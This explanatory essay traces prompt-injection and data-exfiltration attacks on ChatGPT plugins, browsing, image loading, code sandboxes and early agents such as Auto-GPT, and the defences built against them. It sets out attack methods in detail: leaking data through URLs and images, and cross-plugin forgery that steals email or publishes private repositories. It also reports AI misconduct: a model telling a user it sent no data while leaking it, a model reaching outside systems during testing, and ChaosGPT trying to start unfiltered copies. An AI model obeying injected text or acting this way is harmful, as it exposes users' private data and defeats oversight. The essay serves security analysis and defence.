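By 2026, OpenAI was using the name "plugins" again, and in October it added plugins for Apple's iCloud email and calendar. Many of these plugins use MCP, a common standard for connecting models to outside services. OpenAI's current documentation page *MCP server* explains that each tool has a name and a description, which help the model decide when to call it.

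## Read-only browsing as a safeguard

A program that can only read web pages seems less dangerous than one that can also fill in forms, post comments and buy things. OpenAI relied on this idea for WebGPT in 2021 and for ChatGPT's browser in 2023. Read-only access is a good safeguard against a model damaging other people's websites, but a much weaker one against an attacker stealing the user's data.

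### The argument in 2021 and 2023

WebGPT had live access to the web both in use and during training, so Nakano and colleagues considered how it might affect the outside world at both stages. They judged the risk of the model exploiting real-world side effects of its actions to be "very low," because it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. They accepted, citing a science-fiction novel, that a capable enough system might escape these limits, but thought WebGPT was far from able to do so.

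*WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback* gives the example of a model editing Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, a harm that the limits prevented. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably have strengthened the habit if the model had stumbled on it. WebGPT had no access to forms, so it could not make the first edit.

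The 2023 version of the argument concerned the type of request a browser sends. OpenAI allowed ChatGPT's browser to send only GET requests, which it said "reduces (but does not eliminate) certain classes of safety risks." A GET request asks for whatever is at a web address, while a POST request, the usual type for forms, gives the site data to process. By convention, a GET request should not change anything on the site.

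Both versions depend on two premises:

1. To cause harm, the model has to change something outside the conversation.
2. Reading a page does not change anything.

Read-only browsing does prevent a large class of harms, including the Wikipedia edit, an unwanted purchase and an abusive comment posted in the user's name. Its advantage over OpenAI's promise that plugins would act on a user's explicit request is that it doesn't rely on the model's judgment, because the browser can't submit a form however persuasive the text on a web page is.

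By convention, GET requests only retrieve data, but each site decides how to handle them. Google Forms, for example, stores data that arrives in a GET request. In January 2026, Willison described an attack that used this behavior against Superhuman AI, an email assistant. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a hostile message made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to the attacker's Google form. Superhuman treated the problem as urgent and fixed it. Most sites follow the convention, so banning other methods is still useful, but it does not guarantee that nothing gets written.

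### Information in an address

The first premise has a more serious problem, because even a request that only reads a page sends information to the site. Suppose an assistant looks up a forecast at the invented address `weather.example/forecast?town=Lisbon`. Whoever runs the site can see that someone asked about Lisbon, because the server needs the full address to find the right forecast and usually records it in a log. If an attacker runs the site and gets the model to replace "Lisbon" with private text, the attacker can read that text in the log.

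A request to read a web page can also send information. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) acknowledges this danger and says the user may never notice, since an assistant can load an address in the background.

*ChatGPT's New Code Interpreter Has Giant Security Hole*, a Tom's Hardware article, demonstrated such a leak in the second half of 2023. Avram Piltch, the site's editor-in-chief, was following up a report by Johann Rehberger. Piltch gave ChatGPT a file containing a fake password, then the URL of a page he had made, which contained a weather forecast and some instructions. ChatGPT summarized the forecast, but it also sent the file's contents to Piltch's server as part of a URL. The attack often worked, but ChatGPT sometimes refused, and sometimes it only offered a link that Piltch would have had to click.

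WebGPT was better protected because it could not make up a web address. It could write any search query, but the query went to Microsoft rather than to the owner of a hostile page. It also had little to leak, since its context window contained the user's question and public web pages, whereas ChatGPT's could include a long conversation, uploaded files and plugin results.

Even a model that can open only existing links can leak information through its choice of links. Anthropic had stopped its model, Claude, from opening addresses it had composed, but Claude could still follow links on pages it had fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had built a website that exploited this. Claude's path through the links revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem internally, then stopped Claude from following links on fetched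 pages. WebGPT's rule allowed the same kind of leak, but this hardly mattered because WebGPT had so little private information to protect.

### Images that load automatically

The best-known leak of this kind in ChatGPT used images and did not need the browsing plugin. ChatGPT could include an image in an answer by writing the image's address, and the user's browser would then fetch the image to display it. If an injection made the model add private information to that address, the information went to whoever hosted the image, without the user clicking on anything. OpenAI's restriction on its browsing plugin could not prevent this, because the request came from the user's computer.

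Rehberger reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, and the company classed it as "won't fix," according to his Embrace The Red blog post *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. On 14 April, Willison (2023) linked to a description by Roman Samoilenko, who had found the same leak. In Samoilenko's version, the hostile text reached ChatGPT when a user copied a passage from a website and pasted it into the chat, so it worked even for people without browsing or plugins.

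Microsoft had the same problem in Bing Chat and fixed it in May, as Rehberger recalled in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He wrote that OpenAI had shown little interest in fixing it, but did not give the company's reasons. Nobody knew how to prevent injections reliably, which made it more important to close the routes by which data could leave, even if OpenAI could have argued that injection was the real problem because the leak was dangerous only after a successful one.

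By September, Rehberger had found that combining the image leak with plugins that create documents could expose a whole conversation instead of a short piece of text. He sent OpenAI a draft of his findings on 23 September and received only an automated reply. OpenAI kept adding features, and in November it let subscribers build custom versions of ChatGPT. SecurityWeek reported that Rehberger made one that tried to trick people into entering their email address and password, then sent these to an outside server. He described it publicly on 12 December.

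About a week later, more than eight months after the first report, OpenAI introduced a partial fix. ChatGPT's website began checking with an OpenAI server whether an image's address was safe before loading it. In *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, published on Embrace The Red, Rehberger tested the check with 36 addresses on his own site, one for each letter and digit. Nine passed, which was enough to leak a two-letter word. The iPhone app did not have the check yet. Willison (2023) called the fix "half-baked" because OpenAI could have blocked all images from outside sites.

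Other companies dealt with similar leaks. *Trust No AI* (2024) cites reports of fixes by Microsoft, Anthropic, Google and Amazon. Microsoft's quick fix suggests that OpenAI could have acted sooner.

In 2025, the security company Tenable reported a way around OpenAI's check that still worked when the report came out. Rehberger says OpenAI strengthened the check around August 2025, and OpenAI explained the new design in January 2026. ChatGPT now loads an address automatically only if a separate program with no access to users' conversations has already found that exact address on the public web. Otherwise, ChatGPT tries a different site or the user sees a warning. The reasoning is that an address that was already public probably doesn't contain the user's secrets.

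OpenAI considered allowing only well-known sites, but a trusted site can redirect a request to an untrusted one, and people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them. The rule it chose is close to WebGPT's, which allowed only links that already existed on the web, and has a similar gap. Rehberger pointed out that an attacker with enough public pages could still learn something from which ones ChatGPT opened, though he considered the new design a significant improvement.

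Researchers were still finding data leaks in AI assistants in 2025 and 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) covered one in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, and Fadilpašić's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) described three methods of attacking Copilot.

### When nothing leaves the conversation

Blocking every outgoing request would stop these leaks, but a hostile page could still change what the assistant tells the user. Greshake's team had shown this with Bing Chat, which gave false summaries and recommended a particular camera because of text it had read. The first premise fails here too, because the model can cause harm by influencing a user to buy the camera or repeat the false claim.

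OpenAI's Lockdown Mode comes close to purely read-only browsing. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside the company's network. OpenAI introduced the mode for organizations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode also turns off several features, including agent mode and Deep Research, and ChatGPT may not show images in its ordinary answers.

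OpenAI says on its help page *Lockdown Mode* that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of a response. The company promises only that the mode substantially reduces the risk of leaks, and warns that some risk may remain through connected apps or undiscovered techniques. This is a much more careful claim than the general idea that reading is safe. Lockdown Mode is also optional, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

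### The code sandbox and the retrieval plugin

OpenAI made similar arguments about two other parts of the 2023 release, the code interpreter's offline sandbox and the retrieval plugin. In Piltch's test, the contents of a file in the sandbox leaked when ChatGPT loaded a web page. The test did not show that code could escape the sandbox. But the sandbox could work exactly as OpenAI described and still fail to keep its files private, because the model could read them and then send their contents out through a different tool.

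Researchers later found a fault in the sandbox itself. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes an overlooked way to send data out through a background network service. In the demonstration, a user gave lab results to a custom version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. The attacker's server received the patient's name and the medical assessment, while ChatGPT told the user it had not sent the data anywhere.

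This refuted the claim that code in the sandbox could not reach the internet, at least for the version Check Point tested, but it doesn't establish that the 2023 version had the same fault. The attack required the user to paste in a malicious prompt or open a malicious custom GPT, so it was not an indirect injection from a web page. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. In September, Check Point Research reported another hidden channel, this one between the sandboxes of different ChatGPT accounts.

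The retrieval plugin, which searched an organization's own files and emails, had a similar weakness, despite OpenAI's claim that it had no "external effects." To protect privacy, OpenAI advised developers to add only material they were allowed to share with ChatGPT's users. That advice did not guard against hostile instructions in a stranger's email that the organization was entitled to store. Such an email could bring those instructions into a conversation that also contained confidential files, and in 2023 an automatically loaded image could carry the information out without a second plugin.

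Attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which also searches private workplace documents, support this concern. The Next Web reported that researchers at Varonis had extracted data through Copilot's enterprise search after the user clicked once. Earlier, in 2025, Aim Security demonstrated a leak that required no click.

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. The retrieval plugin could provide the first two, and ChatGPT's image display provided the third, so assessing the plugin by itself missed the risk. OpenAI acknowledges this risk in its current advice on Lockdown Mode. It rates reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one, but warns that an attacker may try to steal the data the app supplies.

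### The burden of proof

Nakano and colleagues wrote that as models became more capable, developers should have to meet a higher burden of proof before giving them access to the web, "even at train time." They did not treat read-only access as a permanent answer. They suggested tripwire tests, meant to detect early on that a model is trying to exploit its access. They did not specify how much proof would be enough, but the principle was good because it makes developers responsible for showing that access is safe, instead of leaving outsiders to show that it is dangerous.

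OpenAI did not meet this standard with ChatGPT's browser in 2023. GPT-4 was much more capable than WebGPT and had access to far more private information, yet OpenAI published no measurements of how well the browser's restrictions worked. When Rehberger showed that data could leak through images, OpenAI declined to fix the problem and then extended browsing and plugins to every paying subscriber. Under a higher burden of proof, OpenAI would have had to fix the leak first or explain why it was acceptable.

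By 2025, OpenAI had given up the read-only limit in some products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that the agent in its Atlas browser can click and type as a person would, which makes it "a higher-value target" for attackers. OpenAI used an automated system to search for attacks so that it could defend against them. It also extended its check on addresses to Atlas, and says this check either blocks a suspicious request or shows the user what information would be sent.

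Yet OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that some features with network access carry risks that the industry's safeguards "aren't yet" able to address fully. The company labels these features and lets users decide whether to turn them on. This is more candid than its 2023 announcement, but it leaves part of the decision to people who have much less information than OpenAI.

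The warning about training also turned out to be relevant. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed systems outside the company during an internal cybersecurity test. It was only after this incident that OpenAI tightened network access across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards. Although the incident happened in testing, the pause applied to training, where Nakano and colleagues had also wanted the burden of proof to rise.

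## Plugins acting on instructions from web pages

OpenAI limited its own browser to reading pages, but other companies' plugins could search for flights, open a user's email or change files in a user's account. In May and June 2023, Johann Rehberger showed that text on a web page could trigger these plugins while the user was asking for something else. His demonstrations combined prompt injection with a much older security problem, the confused deputy.

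### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a family goes on holiday, gives a house-sitter the key and asks him to open their post and read it to them over the phone. One letter, from a stranger, asks whoever opens it to leave the family's passports under the doormat. The house-sitter does so, and the stranger collects them. The stranger didn't need a key or have to break the lock, because the house-sitter had permission to be in the house and used it to follow the stranger's instructions.

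*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace the Red, gives the example of a hostile web page that makes a visitor's browser send a command to their home router and change its firewall settings. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. Rehberger called the ChatGPT version "cross plugin request forgery."

Before Zapier's plugin could read someone's Gmail, the user had to sign in and grant it access. Plugins usually did this through OAuth, which gives one service an access token for an account on another without revealing the password. ChatGPT could then ask the plugin for messages, and the plugin would send Gmail the token to retrieve them.

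Suppose the user asks ChatGPT to summarize a stranger's web page, and the page contains an instruction to fetch the user's latest email. If ChatGPT follows it, Zapier receives a properly formed request from ChatGPT, and Gmail receives a valid access token from Zapier. Neither service can tell from the request that the instruction came from the page and not the user.

Prompt injection can make ChatGPT follow instructions on a web page. This is dangerous because ChatGPT can act with the user's permissions, which the attacker lacks, a flaw known as the confused deputy problem. Zapier can limit the danger by asking the user to confirm before it hands over any email, even if nobody knows how to make ChatGPT ignore the page's instructions.

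### Four demonstrations

Rehberger began by adding instructions to the end of a YouTube video's transcript, which made ChatGPT pose as a joking genie when it read the text through the VoxScript plugin. He described the test in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, published on Embrace the Red. He never spoke the instructions in the video, so someone watching it would not have noticed them. The test showed that a legitimate plugin could deliver a stranger's instructions to ChatGPT, but those instructions affected only what ChatGPT wrote.

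When Losey repeated the test, the genie and its joke appeared every time. In the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*, Avram Piltch reported that the injection worked only about 20% of the time, usually adding a joke without the genie. When he edited the transcripts of some of the site's own videos, ChatGPT would tell a joke or quote the lyrics of a Rick Astley song, but it would not print specific text or abandon the summary.

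Both men made only a modest number of attempts, and a language model can answer the same request differently each time, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Piltch could not make the injection work through another video plugin, Video Insights, or through two plugins that read PDFs. He suggested that these might have better security, but he may not have found wording that worked.

Rehberger then found that a web page could make ChatGPT call a different plugin from the one that had fetched the page. When ChatGPT read his page, it started a flight search with Expedia's plugin without any further action by the user. Rehberger concluded that web pages would soon "spend your money." His demonstration spent no money, but it overcame the main obstacle by letting the author of a page reach every plugin the user had turned on.

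Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* describes a successful repeat. The writer added a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii to a copy of one of the site's articles, then asked ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarized the article correctly through WebPilot, a plugin for reading web pages. It then said the user had mentioned wanting a flight, called Expedia's plugin and recommended three flights with booking links. The user would still have had to choose and pay for one.

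On 19 May, Rehberger announced a demonstration that took private information from a user's account. ChatGPT opened his page through WebPilot, used Zapier's plugin to find the latest email in the user's Gmail, and summarized it in about 20 words. It then sent the summary to a server he controlled by including it in a web address. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working example he had seen of an attack that took private data through ChatGPT's plugins.

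Both plugins worked as designed. WebPilot opened addresses, and Zapier's plugin retrieved email for a user who had given it permission. The attack needed both, since WebPilot had no access to the email and Zapier's plugin had not read the hostile page. Rehberger wrote the injection to work in the middle of an ordinary page, so an attacker could place it in a comment without controlling the whole website.

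The security researcher Joseph Thacker (2023) pointed out that, instead of obtaining a twenty-word summary, an attacker could look for a password reset message and use it to take over the victim's other accounts. He also considered letting only the owner of an email account use an assistant connected to it. This does not help, because the attacker never uses the assistant. The attacker can put the injection on a page, or in an advertisement that appears on millions of pages, for the owner's own assistant to read.

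In June, Rehberger moved from attacks that read private data to attacks that changed it. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* describes an attack through Chat With Code, a plugin that could manage a user's projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code. A page that ChatGPT read through WebPilot could cause it to make all of the user's private repositories (GitHub's term for project folders) public. Rehberger also published a milder version of the attack that created a new repository and posted a question in each private one.

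This was the most serious of the four demonstrations in one respect, because the user could not end the problem by closing the conversation, as they could with a strange joke. The code would still be public, and anyone may already have copied it. A company's code might include passwords or an unreleased product.

### Did plugins wait for a request?

OpenAI's plugin announcement said that plugins could act "in response to a user's explicit request." For this to protect people from hostile pages, two things must be true:

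1. A plugin acts only when ChatGPT calls it.
2. ChatGPT calls a plugin only when the user has asked for what the plugin does.

The demonstrations are consistent with the first premise, because every plugin acted on a call from ChatGPT. They refute the second, because the user asked about a web page and ChatGPT searched for flights, opened email or changed a GitHub account.

In the Tom's Hardware test, ChatGPT attributed the request for a flight to the user. Instructing it to act only on the user's wishes would not necessarily have prevented this, because the article's text and the user's messages were in the same context window, and ChatGPT had mistaken one for the other.

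OpenAI could have defended its statement by reading it more loosely, but a reading loose enough to cover emailing a stranger would leave users with no protection. The user had turned on the plugins and asked ChatGPT to open the page. The same announcement said that OpenAI designed the system to call plugins "as needed to fulfill user intent," which leaves the model some freedom to decide what the user needs. Someone who asks for help with a trip to Lisbon probably does want a flight search, even without mentioning one. But a user who turns on an email plugin has not asked ChatGPT to email a stranger.

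Plugins could also take actions the user did not intend without an attacker being involved. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, Rehberger discusses a Reddit user whose conversation with ChatGPT unexpectedly produced a public post on GitHub. The user had turned on Chat With Code and a plugin for reading links, and the post appears to have been an accident.

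In their audit of the plugin store, Iqbal and colleagues found another kind of failure, in which ChatGPT did not follow the user's explicit request. A plugin called Lexi Shopper recommended products from Amazon and mentioned Amazon in the description that ChatGPT received. ChatGPT sent it requests about Amazon even when the user had specified that no third-party service should be involved. When the researchers asked to shop with the plugin of Tira, an Indian beauty retailer, ChatGPT used a different company's plugin that also sold Tira's products.

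### Confirmation outside the chat

When he announced the email demonstration, Rehberger asked why OpenAI had not put a "human in the loop," meaning a person who must approve an action before it happens. The simplest way to do this is to have ChatGPT display a confirmation request in the chat and wait for the user to agree before it fetches an email.

ChatGPT did sometimes ask the user for permission, but this is a weak protection against a hostile page, because the model decides whether to ask and the page can influence the model. Rehberger had seen ChatGPT stop to ask, so he wrote in his injection that it did not need permission. Even if ChatGPT does ask, the question may be misleading, since the model that wrote it is already following someone else's instructions. The plugin also doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't check whether the user agreed, refused or was never asked.

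Zapier promptly fixed its plugin by adding its own confirmation step. According to Saif, in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, users had to approve each request on Zapier's website. Zapier's servers, which had access to the user's email, would not act until they received the approval.

This step works even if the attacker controls everything ChatGPT writes, because Zapier doesn't accept ChatGPT's output as proof that the user has agreed. The approval has to come from someone logged in to Zapier, a requirement Rehberger stressed. If opening the approval link were enough, the injection could make ChatGPT open it through a browsing plugin. With the login requirement, ChatGPT couldn't approve the action that way, because it wouldn't have the user's login.

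The attacker's remaining option is to fool the user. A user who asked for a summary of an article about cats has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong when asked to approve opening their latest email, provided that Zapier's page describes the real action and does not repeat ChatGPT's explanation of it. Confirmation helps less when the action fits the task, because a user who asked for help with email may see another request about email as normal.

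Zapier could also protect only its own plugin. If the user approved a request to read an email, ChatGPT would place the text in the conversation. A hostile page could then make ChatGPT put that text into a web address, and WebPilot would send it out without involving Zapier. Zapier's check would have stopped Rehberger's demonstration as he designed it, but not every leak of an email the user had already chosen to open.

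The other drawback was inconvenience. Saif, who was working on an email plugin, thought that Zapier's extra step made the product worse to use, and asked other developers for a compromise. One reply suggested looking at OpenAI's careers page, and another said that if an easy solution existed, people would already be using it. Developers who took security seriously therefore had to make their plugins more annoying to use, with no assurance that competitors would do the same.

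Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem for every plugin at once. He proposed that, by default, one plugin should not be able to trigger another, especially if the second could do serious harm. He also proposed that ChatGPT show users which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send, and perhaps let them edit the data first. In an earlier post, he had written that users had little or no control once they turned plugins on.

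### OpenAI's plugin review

OpenAI added a rule that it would reject plugins that acted without user confirmation. Someone quoted the rule on the company's forum in a reply to Dariel's post *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*. The quoted criteria gave Zapier as the example to follow and required plugins that acted in the world to use OAuth.

This rule was well chosen because reviewers can test for the confirmation step one plugin at a time. They could not test every combination of plugins. Rehberger counted 445 approved plugins in June, and users could turn on up to three at once, which allows about 14.6 million different sets of three. If every plugin with dangerous powers asks the user to confirm, it matters much less which other plugins are running or what they have read.

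But OpenAI did not enforce the rule reliably. Rehberger found that 51 of the 445 plugins used OAuth, and he examined these because they probably act on the user's behalf and may have access to private data. He tried a few and found more that a web page could misuse, in some cases to steal secrets or run code on another computer, though all of them had passed OpenAI's review.

He did not report how many plugins he tried or how many failed, so the 51 plugins deserved a closer look, but he had not shown them to be unsafe. Some may have had proper confirmation, and some may have used OAuth only to identify their users. The count also leaves out dangerous plugins without OAuth, such as ChatSSHPlug, which Iqbal and colleagues found asked people to enter the password or private key for their server.

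OpenAI removed Chat With Code from the store for lacking user confirmation, but only after the Reddit user's accident reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular forum for programmers. It removed the plugin within hours of that discussion. Rehberger had already published his attack on the plugin, and he wrote in June that he had contacted OpenAI about such problems at least four times over several months, with little or no result. He had also written directly to plugin developers, but some never replied, and some of the contact addresses in the store did not work.

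The review did stop some plugins. In a forum thread called *Plugin Declined by Trust and Safety Team with no additional note*, one developer complained that he had resubmitted his plugin with a new address and OpenAI had rejected it on security grounds because it ran code. He also said reviews took two weeks. In September, though, Rehberger wrote in his Embrace The Red post on data leaks that OpenAI was still not enforcing the confirmation rule consistently.

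According to Iqbal and colleagues, OpenAI's developer documentation required confirmation for requests that might alter a user's data. Even strict enforcement would not have covered requests that only read data, such as opening an email. Ordinary cross-site request forgery is mostly a danger for requests that change something, because the browser normally prevents the hostile page from seeing the reply. Rehberger noted that ChatGPT lacks this protection, because the reply goes into the conversation and an injection can then make ChatGPT send it to the attacker.

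Reviewers also saw a plugin only as it was when the developer submitted it. The plugin ran on the developer's servers, so the developer could change it at any time. OpenAI's policy was to remove plugins that changed, but Iqbal and colleagues thought it would be safer for OpenAI to host the code itself and review every update, as phone app stores do.

Some plugins had more conventional faults in how they connected accounts. BetaNews' *Flaws in ChatGPT extensions allowed access to sensitive data* reported that the security company Salt Labs had found that several plugins did not check the web addresses used during login, which could let an attacker steal a user's credentials. OpenAI and the developers fixed the faults quickly, and Salt Labs found no sign that anyone had exploited them.

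### What OpenAI acknowledged in June 2023

OpenAI addressed the problem publicly on 13 June in an announcement, *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The announcement introduced a way for software developers to connect OpenAI's models to tools in their own products. The developer describes a function, such as one that sends an email, and the model writes a request for it in a fixed format. OpenAI had trained the new models to recognize when a function was needed.

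In the section on this feature, OpenAI wrote that it had learned much about combining tools and language models safely since releasing plugins, but that there were still "open research questions." It linked to a demonstration that text from a tool "can instruct the model to perform unintended actions," and said it was working to reduce this and other risks. OpenAI did not use the term "prompt injection" in the post or say whose demonstration it was, though Rehberger suspected it was his.

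The acknowledgement that text from a tool can make the model act contradicts a premise of OpenAI's safety claim, that the model acts only on the user's request. OpenAI had opened plugins to all its paying subscribers a month earlier, but the announcement for developers did not include a warning for those subscribers.

OpenAI advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to get the user's approval before the model does anything that affects the outside world, such as making a purchase, sending an email or posting publicly.

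The advice about trusted tools is hard to follow. A developer might reasonably have trusted WebPilot, which was not malicious, but its purpose was to fetch pages written by people nobody had vetted. Any tool that reads email also returns text from unvetted people. Developers therefore need to consider who can write the text that a tool returns. Thacker recommended that they keep tools that read the web separate from tools with sensitive access or powers, at least until someone developed a good defense.

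Following the advice about confirmation would have stopped the attack on GitHub repositories, but it might not have stopped the theft of the email. The three examples in the advice are all actions that change something or spend money, while Rehberger's demonstration only involved reading a message and opening a web page. A developer who followed the examples could have allowed both steps without asking the user to confirm them.

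### The audit of 268 plugins

Rehberger tested a handful of plugins in depth, while Iqbal and colleagues set out to study the whole store. They downloaded the manifests of all 268 plugins available on 6 June 2023, along with the API specifications and privacy policies they could obtain, and later added a few newer plugins. Because the survey was nearly complete for that date, they did not have to worry about whether the plugins they studied were typical.

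They started with a list of possible attacks, drawn from earlier research on phones, websites and smart home devices and from their own analysis of what users, plugins and ChatGPT could do to one another. They then read the plugins' files by hand. When a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. They revised the list whenever they found a new possible attack or learned that one was not feasible. The work continued until the end of July.

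The researchers did not mount any attacks or accuse the developers of bad intentions, so each of their main examples combines something they saw with a harm they inferred from it.

| Risk | What the researchers observed | What they inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed credentials | Two plugins for managing servers asked users for login details or direct access | A dishonest developer, or a thief who broke into the developer's systems, could take over the server |
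| Duplicate plugins | Two plugins each appeared twice in the store, with the same code but different hosts | A copy could collect data meant for the original |
| Collection of conversations | A plugin that turned chats into PDFs received passwords that the researchers had typed earlier | Its developer could keep or misuse private conversations |
| Control of a conversation | One plugin's description made ChatGPT answer in English even when nobody was using the plugin | A malicious description could take over the conversation |
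| Invented results | ChatGPT presented shoes as coming from a beauty store, with links that did not work | Users could act on information that no plugin had supplied |
| Taking another service's requests | ChatGPT sent requests for one store to another company's plugin | Developers could divert customers and their data |
| Taking over a topic | Expedia's plugin received every travel request, although two competitors were also on | Developers could shut out competitors by writing forceful descriptions |

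Some of the observations support the inferences better than others. The example of language control is convincing. The AMZPRO plugin helped people write Amazon product listings, and its developer had presumably wanted the listings in English. But with AMZPRO turned on, ChatGPT answered an Urdu request in English and kept using English for the rest of the session. If a harmless instruction in a plugin's description could change ChatGPT's behavior, a harmful one might too, though ChatGPT could have been more likely to refuse it.

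The evidence about duplicates is weaker. When the researchers tried the suspicious copy of a plugin called Upskillr, its server did not respond, so they could not tell whether anyone intended to misuse it. They thought it more likely that ChatGPT had made up the shoes, but they could not rule out a fault in the beauty store's plugin.

Expedia was one of OpenAI's first partners, and its plugin's description told ChatGPT, partly in capital letters, always to use Expedia for travel. Attackers write similar text, but this came from a well-known company, in a plugin that OpenAI had approved. Choosing reputable partners may keep out criminals but still let in businesses that use such instructions to win customers.

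The audit also counted how many plugins could in principle contribute to each type of harm. There were 37 that could manipulate users, 35 that could collect excessive user data, 27 that could help take over a user's account with another service, and six that could take control of ChatGPT itself. A plugin that legitimately manages someone's Spotify playlists could also abuse that access, so the figure of 27 does not mean that 27 plugins were unsafe to use. It does show how often users had to rely on developers to behave well.

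Iqbal and colleagues traced many of the risks to the fact that a plugin could be malicious or faulty. ChatGPT ran all of a user's plugins in a single conversation, which exposed what the user did with one plugin to the others. To limit the damage, the researchers suggested running each plugin separately and passing information between plugins under fixed rules, much as browsers keep websites apart. They also recommended phone-style permissions to limit what each plugin could access. OpenAI had promoted combining plugins as a benefit, and both changes would have made that less convenient.

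The researchers sent their findings to OpenAI before publishing them. OpenAI decided that the issues did not pose a security risk to its platform. It referred the researchers to a different forum for problems with the model itself, such as invented answers and ignored instructions, and they reported those there too. They told OpenAI that they disagreed with its decision because the issues put users and plugin developers at risk as well as the platform.

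OpenAI's answer may have been right in a narrow sense, because a plugin that collects passwords from conversations does not break into OpenAI's servers. But plugin users were OpenAI's customers, and only OpenAI could change how ChatGPT chose between plugins or what it sent them. At least one plugin developer had reported a problem to OpenAI for this reason, according to the researchers, and OpenAI had not fixed it. OpenAI had closed the plugin store by the time the audit appeared in conference proceedings in October 2024.

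### Confirmation as a platform setting

Assistants have since taken over some of the checking that OpenAI left to plugin developers in 2023. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, shows the confirmation prompt itself. According to Microsoft's developer documentation, users can normally choose "always allow" only for GET requests. Requests that may change something need approval each time, although developers can override this for particular operations.

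OpenAI also tried to stop web pages from triggering ChatGPT's tools. In 2024, Rehberger found that his older demonstrations no longer worked when ChatGPT browsed the web, and other researchers told him the same. But Embrace the Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* reported that small changes to the prompt got around the new defenses. Zenity Labs later described a related attack using hidden text in documents that people upload to ChatGPT. A dishonest employee could add such text to any file that colleagues are likely to use.

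By 2026, OpenAI was giving plugin developers much blunter advice than in June 2023. Its *Security & Privacy* page tells developers to assume that prompt injection will reach their servers and to use ChatGPT's confirmation prompts for destructive actions. OpenAI's plugin guidelines require plugins to act only within the task the user has authorized, and forbid descriptions that direct unauthorized actions. After a plugin's first release, however, changes on the developer's server can go live once they pass automated checks, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*.

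Organizations can now decide how often ChatGPT asks for permission to use a connected app. The settings listed on OpenAI's help page range from asking every time to allowing every action, and OpenAI labels the latter as elevated risk. One setting in between lets ChatGPT read information from an app without asking but requires approval for changes. Under that setting, an instruction on a web page could make ChatGPT open a user's email, as in Rehberger's demonstration, unless OpenAI's other defenses stopped it.

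## Human approval in Auto-GPT and other early agents

User confirmation was also the main safeguard in Auto-GPT, an autonomous agent that the programmer Toran Bruce Richards released a week after OpenAI announced plugins. Auto-GPT could work through dozens of steps on the user's own computer, but by default it asked for permission before each command.

### Auto-GPT's loop

Suppose a café owner asks Auto-GPT to compare suppliers of paper cups and save a report. The program sends GPT-4 this goal and a list of commands the program can carry out, such as searching the web, opening a page, writing a file or running code. GPT-4 replies with some reasoning, a proposed step and the command for that step. The program shows the owner the proposal and waits for approval before running the command. It then adds the result to the context window and prompts GPT-4 for the next step.

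A long task can produce more text than fits in the context window, so the program also stores notes. According to Auto-GPT's README, the introductory page for its code, a separate database could hold these notes and supply only the relevant ones. Text from a supplier's website might therefore re-enter the context window many steps later, when the agent was writing the report.

At each pause, the user could approve one command or a chosen number in a row, type feedback, or quit. Auto-GPT also had a continuous mode, which ran commands without approval.

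### BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

Yohei Nakajima, an investor in Seattle, had described a similar agent on Twitter on 28 March 2023, two days before Auto-GPT appeared. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Nakajima had wanted to see whether GPT-4 could run a whole company by itself. Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East, more modestly, that he was trying to automate some of his routine work by copying how he handled his own to-do list. His program, BabyAGI, kept a list of tasks, worked on them one by one, added new ones and reordered the list.

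A friend suggested the name BabyAGI, which refers to artificial general intelligence, but Nakajima wrote in the README that he did not mean to imply that the program was AGI. The first version was 140 lines long and only produced text. Other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet.

Someone also used Auto-GPT to create ChaosGPT, an agent whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. It tried to start copies of ChatGPT that would ignore their content filters, but failed.

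### Warnings and an implied claim

Auto-GPT and BabyAGI came with many more warnings than safety claims. Auto-GPT's developers called it "just an experiment" and provided it without warranty. Users had to accept all the risks, including data loss and system failure, and agree to cover the developers' costs if someone sued. For tasks that needed high security, the developers recommended a virtual machine, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer.

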